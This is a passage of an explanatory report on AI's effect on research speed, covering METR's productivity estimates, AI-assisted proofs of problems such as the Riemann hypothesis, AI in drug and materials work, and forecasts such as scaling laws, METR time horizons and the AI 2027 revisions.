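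Even an accurate answer can mislead if people use AI for work they did not do before. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build, in an hour, a chart-viewing tool that would have taken twenty hours by hand. That is a twentyfold speed-up, but nobody would have spent that long on the tool, so its value may be closer to that of two hours' work. METR therefore distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in the value of everything a person produces, which is the only one of the three that is much use for judging the pace of research.

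In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out that value from the eightfold rise in code output that Anthropic had reported for the second quarter of the year. Suppose Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, there would be no point in writing more than twice as much code, since even instant coding could only double the other work. An eightfold rise therefore means either that more code can partly make up for less of the other work, or that much of the code is wasted.

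If none of the extra code is wasted, the gain in research is large under quite different assumptions. With a geometric average of the two kinds of work, eight times as much code corresponds to about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of eight). With a harmonic average, it corresponds to about 2.7 times as much. Kwa concluded that AI had plausibly more than doubled researchers' output. Some colleagues at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

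The estimate's weak point is that it counts lines of code, as Kwa recognises in the note, which METR published. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. Twice as many lines would by itself cut the eightfold rise in code to fourfold, and the estimated increase in research from 2.8 times to 2 times. AI may also speed people up more than twentyfold on minor code that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code, or researchers may be producing code because it is fun. These problems get worse as code gets easier to produce. By the square-root formula, Anthropic's later figure of 45 times as much code would mean 6.7 times as much research, but by then a larger share of it is probably code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

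Kwa guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for Anthropic's research as a whole to go twice as fast, since research also needs computing power. Cotra's figure is higher, at ten times, mainly because it is for doubling the speed of all AI progress, including the part that comes from using more chips, rather than of research alone.

### From benchmarks to real research

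All the estimates of a doubling concern clearly specified tasks, and AI can now do some very long ones. In April 2026 METR reported that AI agents could rebuild a 16,000-line program, a job that would take a person weeks. The original program shows exactly what the new one has to do, whereas a researcher often has to decide what would count as a good result.

Epoch AI tested models on this less defined kind of work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. They did best at analysing a data centre,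 where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. If two models with similar index scores can be 17 points apart on real work, the same rise in the index can bring very different gains in research. This is a reason for caution about METR's 1.9, which measures points on a similar index. But the test compared models at one moment, so it can't show whether real work is improving faster or slower than the index. And a model that falls short of an employee's standard can still save the employee a lot of time, as Anthropic's staff report.

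The index can also understate how much AI progress has sped up. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. Kinniment and colleagues, who evaluated public models for METR in November 2026, concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

If the doubled pace lasted two years, scientists would have models in late 2028 that would otherwise arrive in late 2030. Whether they would discover more depends on what limits their research. AI research is close to the best case for AI assistance, because its experiments run on computers and its researchers know the tools better than anyone. A laboratory that has to grow cells or recruit patients would probably gain less from the same models.

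## What AI has changed in science and technology so far

During 2026, AI solved old problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science far faster than people ever had. It has also produced impressive results in physics, biology and materials science, but in those fields it has mostly shortened the thinking that comes before an experiment. The experiments take about as long as they used to.

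### Four proofs in four weeks

Between 26 October and 23 November 2026, companies announced that AI had settled four problems that had been open for 18 to 167 years.

The oldest is the Riemann hypothesis. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any number x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the error in that estimate to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He proposed that all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. If they do, the error is never much larger than the square root of x.

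On 6 October, OpenAI published a proof that the zeros at least stay away from the edges of the strip that contains them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin sliver of the strip, which got narrower further up. OpenAI's result ruled out a quarter of the strip and limited the error to roughly x^(7/8). For primes below 10^80, that limit is about 10^70, and the full hypothesis would lower it to about 10^40.

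Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with Claude about six weeks later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge's letter explaining how they divided the work. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a simpler counterpart of the whole numbers, using an ingredient that the whole numbers seem to lack. Alpöge thought of combining two methods that worked in a simplified version of the problem, and steered Claude towards a realistic setting that resembled it. There they imitated the missing ingredient by chaining many copies of a known construction. Claude proposed the length of the chain, about √X links for primes up to X, which Alpöge expected to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

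So an expert chose the approach, and Claude did most of the work. Alpöge published the proof before mastering all the mathematics around it. Despite 167 years of failed attempts, a proof may have been close even without AI. On the day of the announcement, mathematicians learned that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The draft still has serious gaps, but if Masullo can fill them, people would probably have had a proof within a few years without AI.

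Two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean confirmed Alpöge's proof within a day. They used several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran the checks on a plain export of the proof so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the Riemann hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026).

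AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. With n letters there are 2ⁿ choices. Some methods were already faster than trying every choice, but all the known ones still multiplied their work by some fixed factor with each added letter. The hypothesis held that every method must, but AI found an algorithm whose work grows more slowly. For example, if the work grew as 2 to the power √n (not the algorithm's actual speed), going from 100 letters to 400 would raise it from 2¹⁰ steps to 2²⁰, instead of from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁰⁰.

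On 16 October, OpenAI's model found a proof refuting the exponential time hypothesis, and OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The algorithm in the Lean version is slightly slower than the one in the paper but still fast enough to refute the hypothesis, Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports. Anthropic announced its own refutation on the same day as OpenAI. Hundreds of studies had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, and they now need a new basis. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, expects almost no one outside the field to be affected immediately. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, he adds that researchers used to do both the solving and the explaining, and that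 AI may now do most of the solving.

Valiant's 1979 conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, is about two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each has more than six billion terms when written out in full. A shortcut from school algebra gives the determinant in fewer than a thousand multiplications, but it relies on the minus signs, and nobody had found anything comparable for the permanent. The conjecture is that the work needed to calculate the permanent using additions and multiplications always grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

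Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture on 23 November. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof and is listed as the author of the 70-page paper, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. When Anthropic released the proof, only programs had checked it. Three independently written checkers accepted it, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

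The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, from 2008, is about the limits of quantum computers. They can be exponentially faster than ordinary computers when a problem has a hidden pattern, as factoring does. Random data almost never has such a pattern, and Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers then lose this exponential advantage, at least when speed is measured by how often the computer reads the data. They showed that this would follow if every fairly simple polynomial whose value varies enough has at least one input with a large influence on it. An ordinary computer could then get most of the answer by reading the influential inputs first.

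The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the quantum computing conjecture with a research system running a then-unreleased Anthropic model. David Turturean, who built the system, gave it the problem and checked the results. The system had a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. It built on work by several mathematicians, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). People were also making progress by themselves. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that four Stanford researchers had proved a special case in August. The proof checker Lean verified the four final theorems, but one of the paper's results still relies on earlier work that nobody has translated into Lean. Aaronson thinks the proof is correct but does not fully understand it,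 according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

### A backlog or a lasting rate

Four famous results could be a lucky streak, but they came at the end of a much longer run:

| Date in 2026 | What AI solved |
|---|---|
| May | The Erdős unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart |
| 1 August | Ten open problems, or large parts of them |
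| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow |
| 6 October | 372 problems, some of them only in part |
| 26 October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Kakeya conjecture |
| 6 November | The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP |

The seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, give a rough comparison with the past. In the following 26 years, people solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. AI then helped to solve two more, Navier–Stokes and Riemann, within eleven weeks. That rate is well above the tenfold threshold for a steep acceleration, but it would have to last to count as one.

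The October release gives the best evidence on whether it will. OpenAI tried one model on about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt, and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. By OpenAI's count, 63% of those results were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases, so the model completely solved about 6% of all the problems. The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computation at $100 to $1,000.

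At that price, many problems may have stayed open in 2026 only because no one had given them to a model. thezvi describes an example from August in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. One of the ten results proved that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory. After OpenAI announced it, people gave the problem to two models already on the market, and both found proofs. A backlog of such problems can produce a large burst of results that ends once people have tried models on all of them.

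Suppose mathematicians pose 50 new problems of this standard every year, and AI can solve 9% of them. An AI that never improves would solve four or five new problems a year once it had tried all the old ones. If the share it can solve instead doubles each year, from 9% to 19%, 37% and 74%, the old list runs out in the fourth year. After that, AI can solve problems only as fast as someone poses them. The number of old problems solved each year will therefore fall in either case, so we can't tell from the fall whether AI has stopped improving.

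If AI removes the struggle with old problems, new ones may also become scarcer, unless AI learns to pose them too. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that good conjectures are a limited resource. Mathematicians come up with new ones while struggling with old ones, because the struggle teaches them which methods and guesses are promising.

Some results suggest that AI is doing more than clearing a backlog. Many of the new proofs build on one another. Four other papers in the October release cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Another proof in that release extends a famous theorem about whole numbers to fractions, showing that no algorithm can decide, for every equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the release. Several of the November results share a framework based on the geometry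 of tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions), which suggests that AI is also producing reusable tools. When Anthropic first asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude produced only a smaller theorem about the zeta function, as a by-product, but the hypothesis was resolved later the same year.

It is less clear whether AI builds theories, the general ideas that let mathematicians ask new questions. For example, someone who has never heard of negative numbers can't subtract three from two. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's partial result but thinks the full proof uses "completely different ingredients", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to tell how much of the proof is new theory.

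The change is also visible outside the companies' announcements. In November, Yupan Liu used AI to help prove that two messages are as powerful as three in a certain kind of quantum protocol. Aaronson, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH*T* (2026), thinks this would have been one of the year's top results in complexity theory as recently as 2025, but now has to make an effort to remember that it happened.

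This evidence makes a lasting speed-up in mathematics more likely than a temporary one from clearing a backlog, but a few months of results can't settle the question. A developer could settle much of it by giving each new model the same list of problems and the same amount of computation. If later models keep solving a larger share of the problems earlier ones could not, the rate is rising because AI is improving. OpenAI's published success rates, which Leech and colleagues report as 45% for an earlier announcement and 9% for October, don't allow this comparison because the two lists of problems were different. It would also help to record how quickly AI solves problems first posed in 2027, since those can't belong to any backlog, and how often mathematicians use the new theorems in their own work.

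### From theorems to machines

Some of the new mathematics concerns calculations that computers do constantly. On 24 November, OpenAI proved how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two square tables of numbers must grow with the tables' width, a question open since 1969. The number grows as the cube of the width with the school method, and as the width to the power 2.25 with the best possible method. AI models spend most of their computation on such multiplications. OpenAI also found a method that needs fewer steps than the fast Fourier transform, which phones, radar and medical scanners use to process signals.

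Neither result has yet made a machine faster. Both describe what happens as the data gets very large, and they ignore the constant overhead of a more complicated method. The new Fourier method replaces a factor of log n with its square root. For a million measurements, that factor falls from about 20 to about 4.5, so the new method would be slower than the old one if its constant overhead were five times as large. According to a comment on the matrix result in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice.

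In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed, almost without human help, quantum circuits that beat the best published ones. One design cut the resources needed for the most demanding step of an optimisation algorithm to about a twelfth, and another came from a single 53-hour run, according to Infobae. Researchers can count a circuit's operations without building it, which helps to explain why progress was so quick. They still need a quantum computer large enough to run the circuit before they can benefit from the saving.

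In physics, even a sound calculation may fail to describe nature. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the standard account of particles and forces, makes mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists is examining the 1,147-page text, which OpenAI has not released. According to Hindustan Times, many physicists had long taken the conclusion for granted because the theory's predictions match experiments. The proof would therefore mainly fill a gap in mathematics, rather than add to what physicists know about the world.

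Physicists would learn more from a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to get a realistic one from AI and failed, according to Defector. The researcher had no precise statement to prove and no way to check an answer by computer. Matt Pines, who runs Physical Superintelligence, makes a similar distinction between mathematics and physics. The company is working on how to confirm its calculations by experiment as efficiently as possible.

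### Proteins and medicines

AlphaFold has had more time to change a field than any other AI tool for science. DeepMind released the second version in 2021. Over the previous half century, researchers had determined the shapes of fewer than 200,000 proteins by experiment. Within about a year of the release, AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million. There has been no extraordinary boom in new medicines since, which suggests that unknown protein shapes were not the main obstacle to developing them.

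A 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures than similar scientists who did not. This increase is encouraging, and probably occurred because predicted shapes make experimental data easier to interpret. But scientists with promising projects may be more likely to try AlphaFold, so it may not have caused the whole gain. Even if it did, a 40% increase is far smaller than the thousandfold rise in predicted shapes.

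AI can also design proteins that don't exist in nature. In November 2026, OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins that its general-purpose model GPT-6.2, with help from specialised models, had designed to bind to five targets. About 11% of the designs bound. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory needs to test 26 to have a 95% chance of at least one success, which is practical for a small team.

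RFdiffusion, a specialised program published in 2023, had already achieved a 19% success rate in its developers' tests, though on different targets. The new development is that a model built for general use could do much of the work, so more scientists may be able to try it. To become a drug, a protein must not only attach to its target but also do something useful there, survive in the body and cause no serious harm.

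AI has also sped up the interpretation of biological data. OpenAI used thousands of AI agents to study an atlas of the mouse brain that records how switching off individual genes affects different types of brain cell. Each agent studied one gene, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. According to Noahpinion, OpenAI's team estimated that people working one gene at a time would have needed months to a year to do the same work. The agents reproduced earlier human findings and suggested new leads on brain disease, which laboratories still have to test.

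Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is further along. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein to attack and to design the molecule. The dates show which stages were unusually fast:

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing the drug | Mid-2019 to February 2021 | About 18 months |
| Preparing for trials in people | February 2021 to early 2022 | About a year |
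| From the first safety trial to the start of Phase 3 | Early 2022 to September 2026 | About four and a half years |
| Phase 3 and approval, if all goes well | From September 2026 | Three to four years |

The first stage commonly takes four or five years, so AI may have saved about three. The trials have gone at an ordinary pace. The stages add up to 10 to 11 years, compared with 13 or 14 if the first had taken the usual time. The saving is useful, but it makes the whole process only about a quarter faster.

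A drug that works better than most could still shorten the later stages, as Amodei hopes. The Phase 2 results were promising, with patients on the highest dose gaining an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks while those on a placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients, divided among four groups, and one drug can't show whether AI produces better drugs in general. Researchers would need to compare the success rates of many AI-designed drugs with those of ordinary ones, and most AI-designed drugs have not finished their trials.

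### A battery material

Chemists can test a new material much faster than doctors can test a drug, but the same division appears in materials research. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported in 2024 that they had used AI and physics simulations to narrow 32 million candidate materials to 18 in about 80 hours of computing. They were looking for a solid that could replace the flammable liquid inside a battery. Chemists made the leading candidates, which use sodium in place of some of the lithium, and measured how well they conduct.

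The project took less than nine months to reach a working prototype. Screening took only 80 hours of that, so a model that screened candidates instantly would have saved only a few days. But a laboratory could gain a great deal if better screening spared it hundreds of failed experiments. A battery maker would still have to find out whether the prototype's material conducts well enough, lasts for thousands of charges and is cheap to produce.

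### What the pattern supports

The order in which AI has changed fields fits the prediction that those consisting mostly of thinking would change first. It also fits another explanation, that AI does best where a computer can check the answer. Mathematics has both advantages, so AI's success there doesn't show which matters more. The failed attempt at quantum gravity slightly favours the second explanation, because the work was mostly thinking but a computer couldn't check the answer. If that explanation is right, AI may be slow to transform fields such as history or economic theory, even though they need no laboratories. *Understanding AI* acknowledges that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

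None of these discoveries can have affected national productivity much yet. The Riemann proof has no immediate practical use, no doctor can prescribe rentosertib, and the new matrix method doesn't run faster on real machines. If official statistics show productivity growing faster in 2026, the likelier causes are AI doing ordinary office work and programming, heavy investment, or the usual noise in the figures. According to Noahpinion, there are signs that science is speeding up, but it is far too early to tell how much AI will add to total factor productivity growth. A drug now entering its final trials is unlikely to affect productivity figures before the 2030s.

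## How well trends in today's AI predict what comes next

Forecasters who expect today's methods to continue can draw on years of measurements, which nobody has for an untried kind of AI. They extrapolate trends in models' training error, the amount of computation companies buy, or the length of the tasks AI completes, and some combine all three in a scenario. The measurements are often good, and most of the uncertainty comes from using them to predict what AI will be able to do.

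### Scaling laws

A language model in training learns to predict the next token of a text, and its error falls as developers use more computation. Over the range that researchers have tested, the fall follows a simple curve called a scaling law:

error = a × C^(−b)

A model's error can be estimated as aC^(−b), where C is the amount of computation used to train it, and researchers find the constants a and b by training small models. In 2020, a team at OpenAI estimated b at about 0.05. At that value, ten times the computation lowers the error by 11%, and a thousand times lowers it by 29%. OpenAI later accurately predicted GPT-4's final error on a body of computer code, using models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computation.

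A forecast of this kind assumes that developers keep using similar methods and data. It predicts the error well, but no formula predicts whether a model with a 29% lower error will be able to design an experiment. The forecast also leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run.

*AI #197* reports that OpenAI recently published data showing how its models' perplexity, measured before post-training, has fallen over time, and suggested using it to track the pace of AI. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's error in predicting the next token, and is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. Unlike a test score, it doesn't reach a maximum after a year or two, but it is just as hard to translate into useful abilities.

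### A thousand times the computation by 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends the growth of computation and asks whether anything would stop it before 2030:

| Input | Growth per year | What the trend implies for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4-fold to 5-fold | About 1,000 times the 2025 level |
| Installed capacity of leading AI chips | 2.3-fold | About 60 times the 2025 level |
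| Power for the largest AI models | 2.1-fold | Gigawatts, close to the average demand of a large city |
| Training data | 2.7-fold until recently | A shift to images, video and AI-generated data as good human text runs short |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 3-fold | Hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to justify a $200 billion computing cluster |

Epoch AI concludes that none of these inputs has to run out by 2030. Companies can spread a training run over several data centres if one site can't get enough power, and models can generate much of the data for reinforcement learning. A loss of investor confidence, strict regulation or a chip shortage could still slow the growth, while AI that automates AI research could speed it up.

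The supply of AI chips leaves little room for training runs to keep growing at the same rate after 2030. In 2025 a leading training run used about 2.5% of installed chip capacity, but training runs are growing about twice as fast as that capacity. By the time a run used a thousand times as much computation, it would need roughly 40% to 70% of the world's leading AI chips, unless it also lasted longer. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, also predicts that continued growth after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. The same trend therefore supports rapid progress until about 2030 and a slowdown after that, unless a cheaper way to improve AI is found by then.

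Epoch AI uses a pattern in test results to predict what AI will be able to do with more computation. Once models begin to improve at a task as they get larger, they usually keep improving. Epoch AI expects that by 2030 AI will write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language, help mathematicians turn sketches of proofs into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory methods in biology. It calls these predictions a minimum because the method can't cover tasks at which models have not started to improve.

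One of its examples of such a task was proving a substantial new theorem without help. About a year later, AI was doing this regularly. The forecast was right as a minimum, but it was no help in predicting the most important change in mathematics. The forecast for medicine looks better. Epoch AI thought it unlikely that any drug AI had contributed to would be approved by 2030, because drugs approved by then would have to be in development already. Rentosertib was already in development, and it could become an exception if its final trial and approval take no more than three or four years.

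### Time horizons

Trends in scores on a single test are hard to extend into the future because models soon get nearly everything right. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone in 2013 could have predicted the speech recognition scores of 2015, but not that reading comprehension scores would rise quickly after 2016. Forecasters also can't predict scores on the tests that will be used in 2035, because those tests don't exist yet.

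METR's time horizon avoids this because it puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. METR reads the horizon off a curve fitted to a model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports. Those two numbers give a k of about 0.8, and on the same curve GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only at tasks that take a person about half a minute.

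METR does not publish 99% horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty tasks would distort the result. The half-minute figure is therefore only a rough guide, but it shows that a 50% horizon is much longer than the tasks someone could hand over without checking.

In 2019, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. By 2025, o3 had reached nearly two hours, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. METR announced in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over those six years. In January 2026, it estimated the trend again with 228 tasks instead of 170:

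| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, old and new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold and 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold and 17-fold |

The doubling times come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), whose estimates for models from before 2023 are the same in both versions. The horizon has clearly grown faster since 2024, but how much faster depends on the tasks used to measure it. Replacing and adding some tasks raised the estimated growth since 2024 from 10-fold to 17-fold a year, though the models were largely the same. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that METR's chart showed one doubling every four months and that growth was still exponential on some abilities.

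*METR Time Horizons* predicts that this pace will slow back to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning can't keep taking a larger share of training computation. Even so, two years at the faster pace would make the horizon about ten times as long as the old trend implied. Commenters noticed that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 50% success had jumped above the earlier trend while its horizon at 80% success was close to it, so part of the jump may be a measurement error.

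### When the tasks run out

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The January set had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of them and used estimates for the rest. Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR on the result for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

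As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts 31 tasks that each take a person ten hours, and its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's. If it completes 27 of them, the formula gives a horizon of roughly 100 hours, and if it completes 29, roughly 270 hours. Those two extra successes, which could be luck or a scoring mistake, would look like almost six months of progress if horizons double every four months.

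Kinniment and colleagues used a wider set of tasks in November, and the results show how models do when a task depends on judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to what a researcher does, but drawing a trend through the results will take several more generations of models.

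### Two curves that look alike at first

Even perfect test tasks would not show whether the horizon's doubling time is constant or shrinking. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes 20 months to double five times, a 32-fold gain. If the first doubling takes four months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, because better AI speeds up AI research, the same gain takes about 16.4 months, which is less than four months sooner.

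| Month | Steady doublings | Doublings that get 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 times the initial horizon | 6.6 times |
| 20 | 32 times | 96 times |
| 30 | 181 times | About 9,100 times |
| 36 | 512 times | About 3.8 million times |
| 40 | 1,024 times | No limit |

The accelerating curve goes to infinity at month 40. Its first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. Ord's argument about generation times implies that a real process would change before then. But a forecaster deciding whether to predict a thousandfold gain or a far larger one needs to know well before month 40 which curve applies.

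After ten months the curves differ by only 17%, which is much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. Its range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under 3 hours to about 12, a fourfold spread. Even the threefold gap between the curves at month 20 would fit inside its range for Opus 4.6, which is 5 to 66 hours. Forecasters can reduce the uncertainty by averaging over many models, but few are available because the fast trend began only in 2024.

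In its first paper, METR found that exponential growth fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity. Most of that period came before growth sped up, so the result can't show which curve best fits the models released since. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it starts to bend, and METR notes that small changes in the early data would greatly change where it levels off.

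### AI 2027 and its revisions

A scenario model combines such trends with assumptions about how they affect each other. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and sets off an intelligence explosion. The project has since built a more detailed model and changed its dates several times:

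| Forecast made in | What the project expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fully automated programming in 2027, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated programming in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, as the model's central dates |
| April 2026 | Automated programming in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| August 2026 | A 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
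| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

A company reaches the automated programming milestone when it would rather lose all its software engineers than its AI programmers, and the superhuman AI researcher milestone when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. 一色 writes in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the December dates were later partly because the new model took more account of shortages of power, data centres and chips.

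The model used METR's trend to estimate when AI would reach the horizon needed for automated programming, but forecasters have to choose how long that horizon is. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered it from three years to one, at 80% success, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. He also shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. At that rate, lowering the required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

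By August, the team had concluded that this method had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to automated programming. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, because an engineer whom AI doesn't help works at 1 times the old speed, and estimate how fast the remainder doubles. This is closer to what they want to predict, but it relies on engineers' estimates of their own speed, and such estimates were poor in METR's trial.

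The project has also checked its scenario against events. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, so two years of the story would take about three. Seven months later, they changed their minds because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. The April check covered many predictions about 2025, while the November one covers a single quantity at a single company.

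In August, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. To update the model, the team kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. But when a model gives such a low probability to something that then happens, the model may be wrong, and the few simulated futures that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons. The team acknowledges this and lists possible mistakes without settling on one.

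Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several use the same Anthropic data or the same staff surveys, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The dates are also sensitive to METR's doubling. If Anthropic's pace has risen only 1.4-fold, as some readings of the public data suggest, AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.3, which would have surprised few people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, thezvi reports.

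### Errors in both directions

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In 2021, forecasters hired by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of competition problems by mid-2022, but it solved 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical AI expert gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The typical superforecaster, a generalist with an unusually accurate record, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

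AI's results were more surprising on harder problems. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the most cautious quarter of the experts put AI's chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 30% or less, which is at most about 2.4% a year. AI helped to solve two of these problems in 2026. One unlikely event doesn't discredit a forecast, but errors in the same direction on easy, hard and famous problems are hard to explain by chance. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, describes the same pattern in image recognition, language and science questions, where AI matched people on many new tests much sooner than expected.

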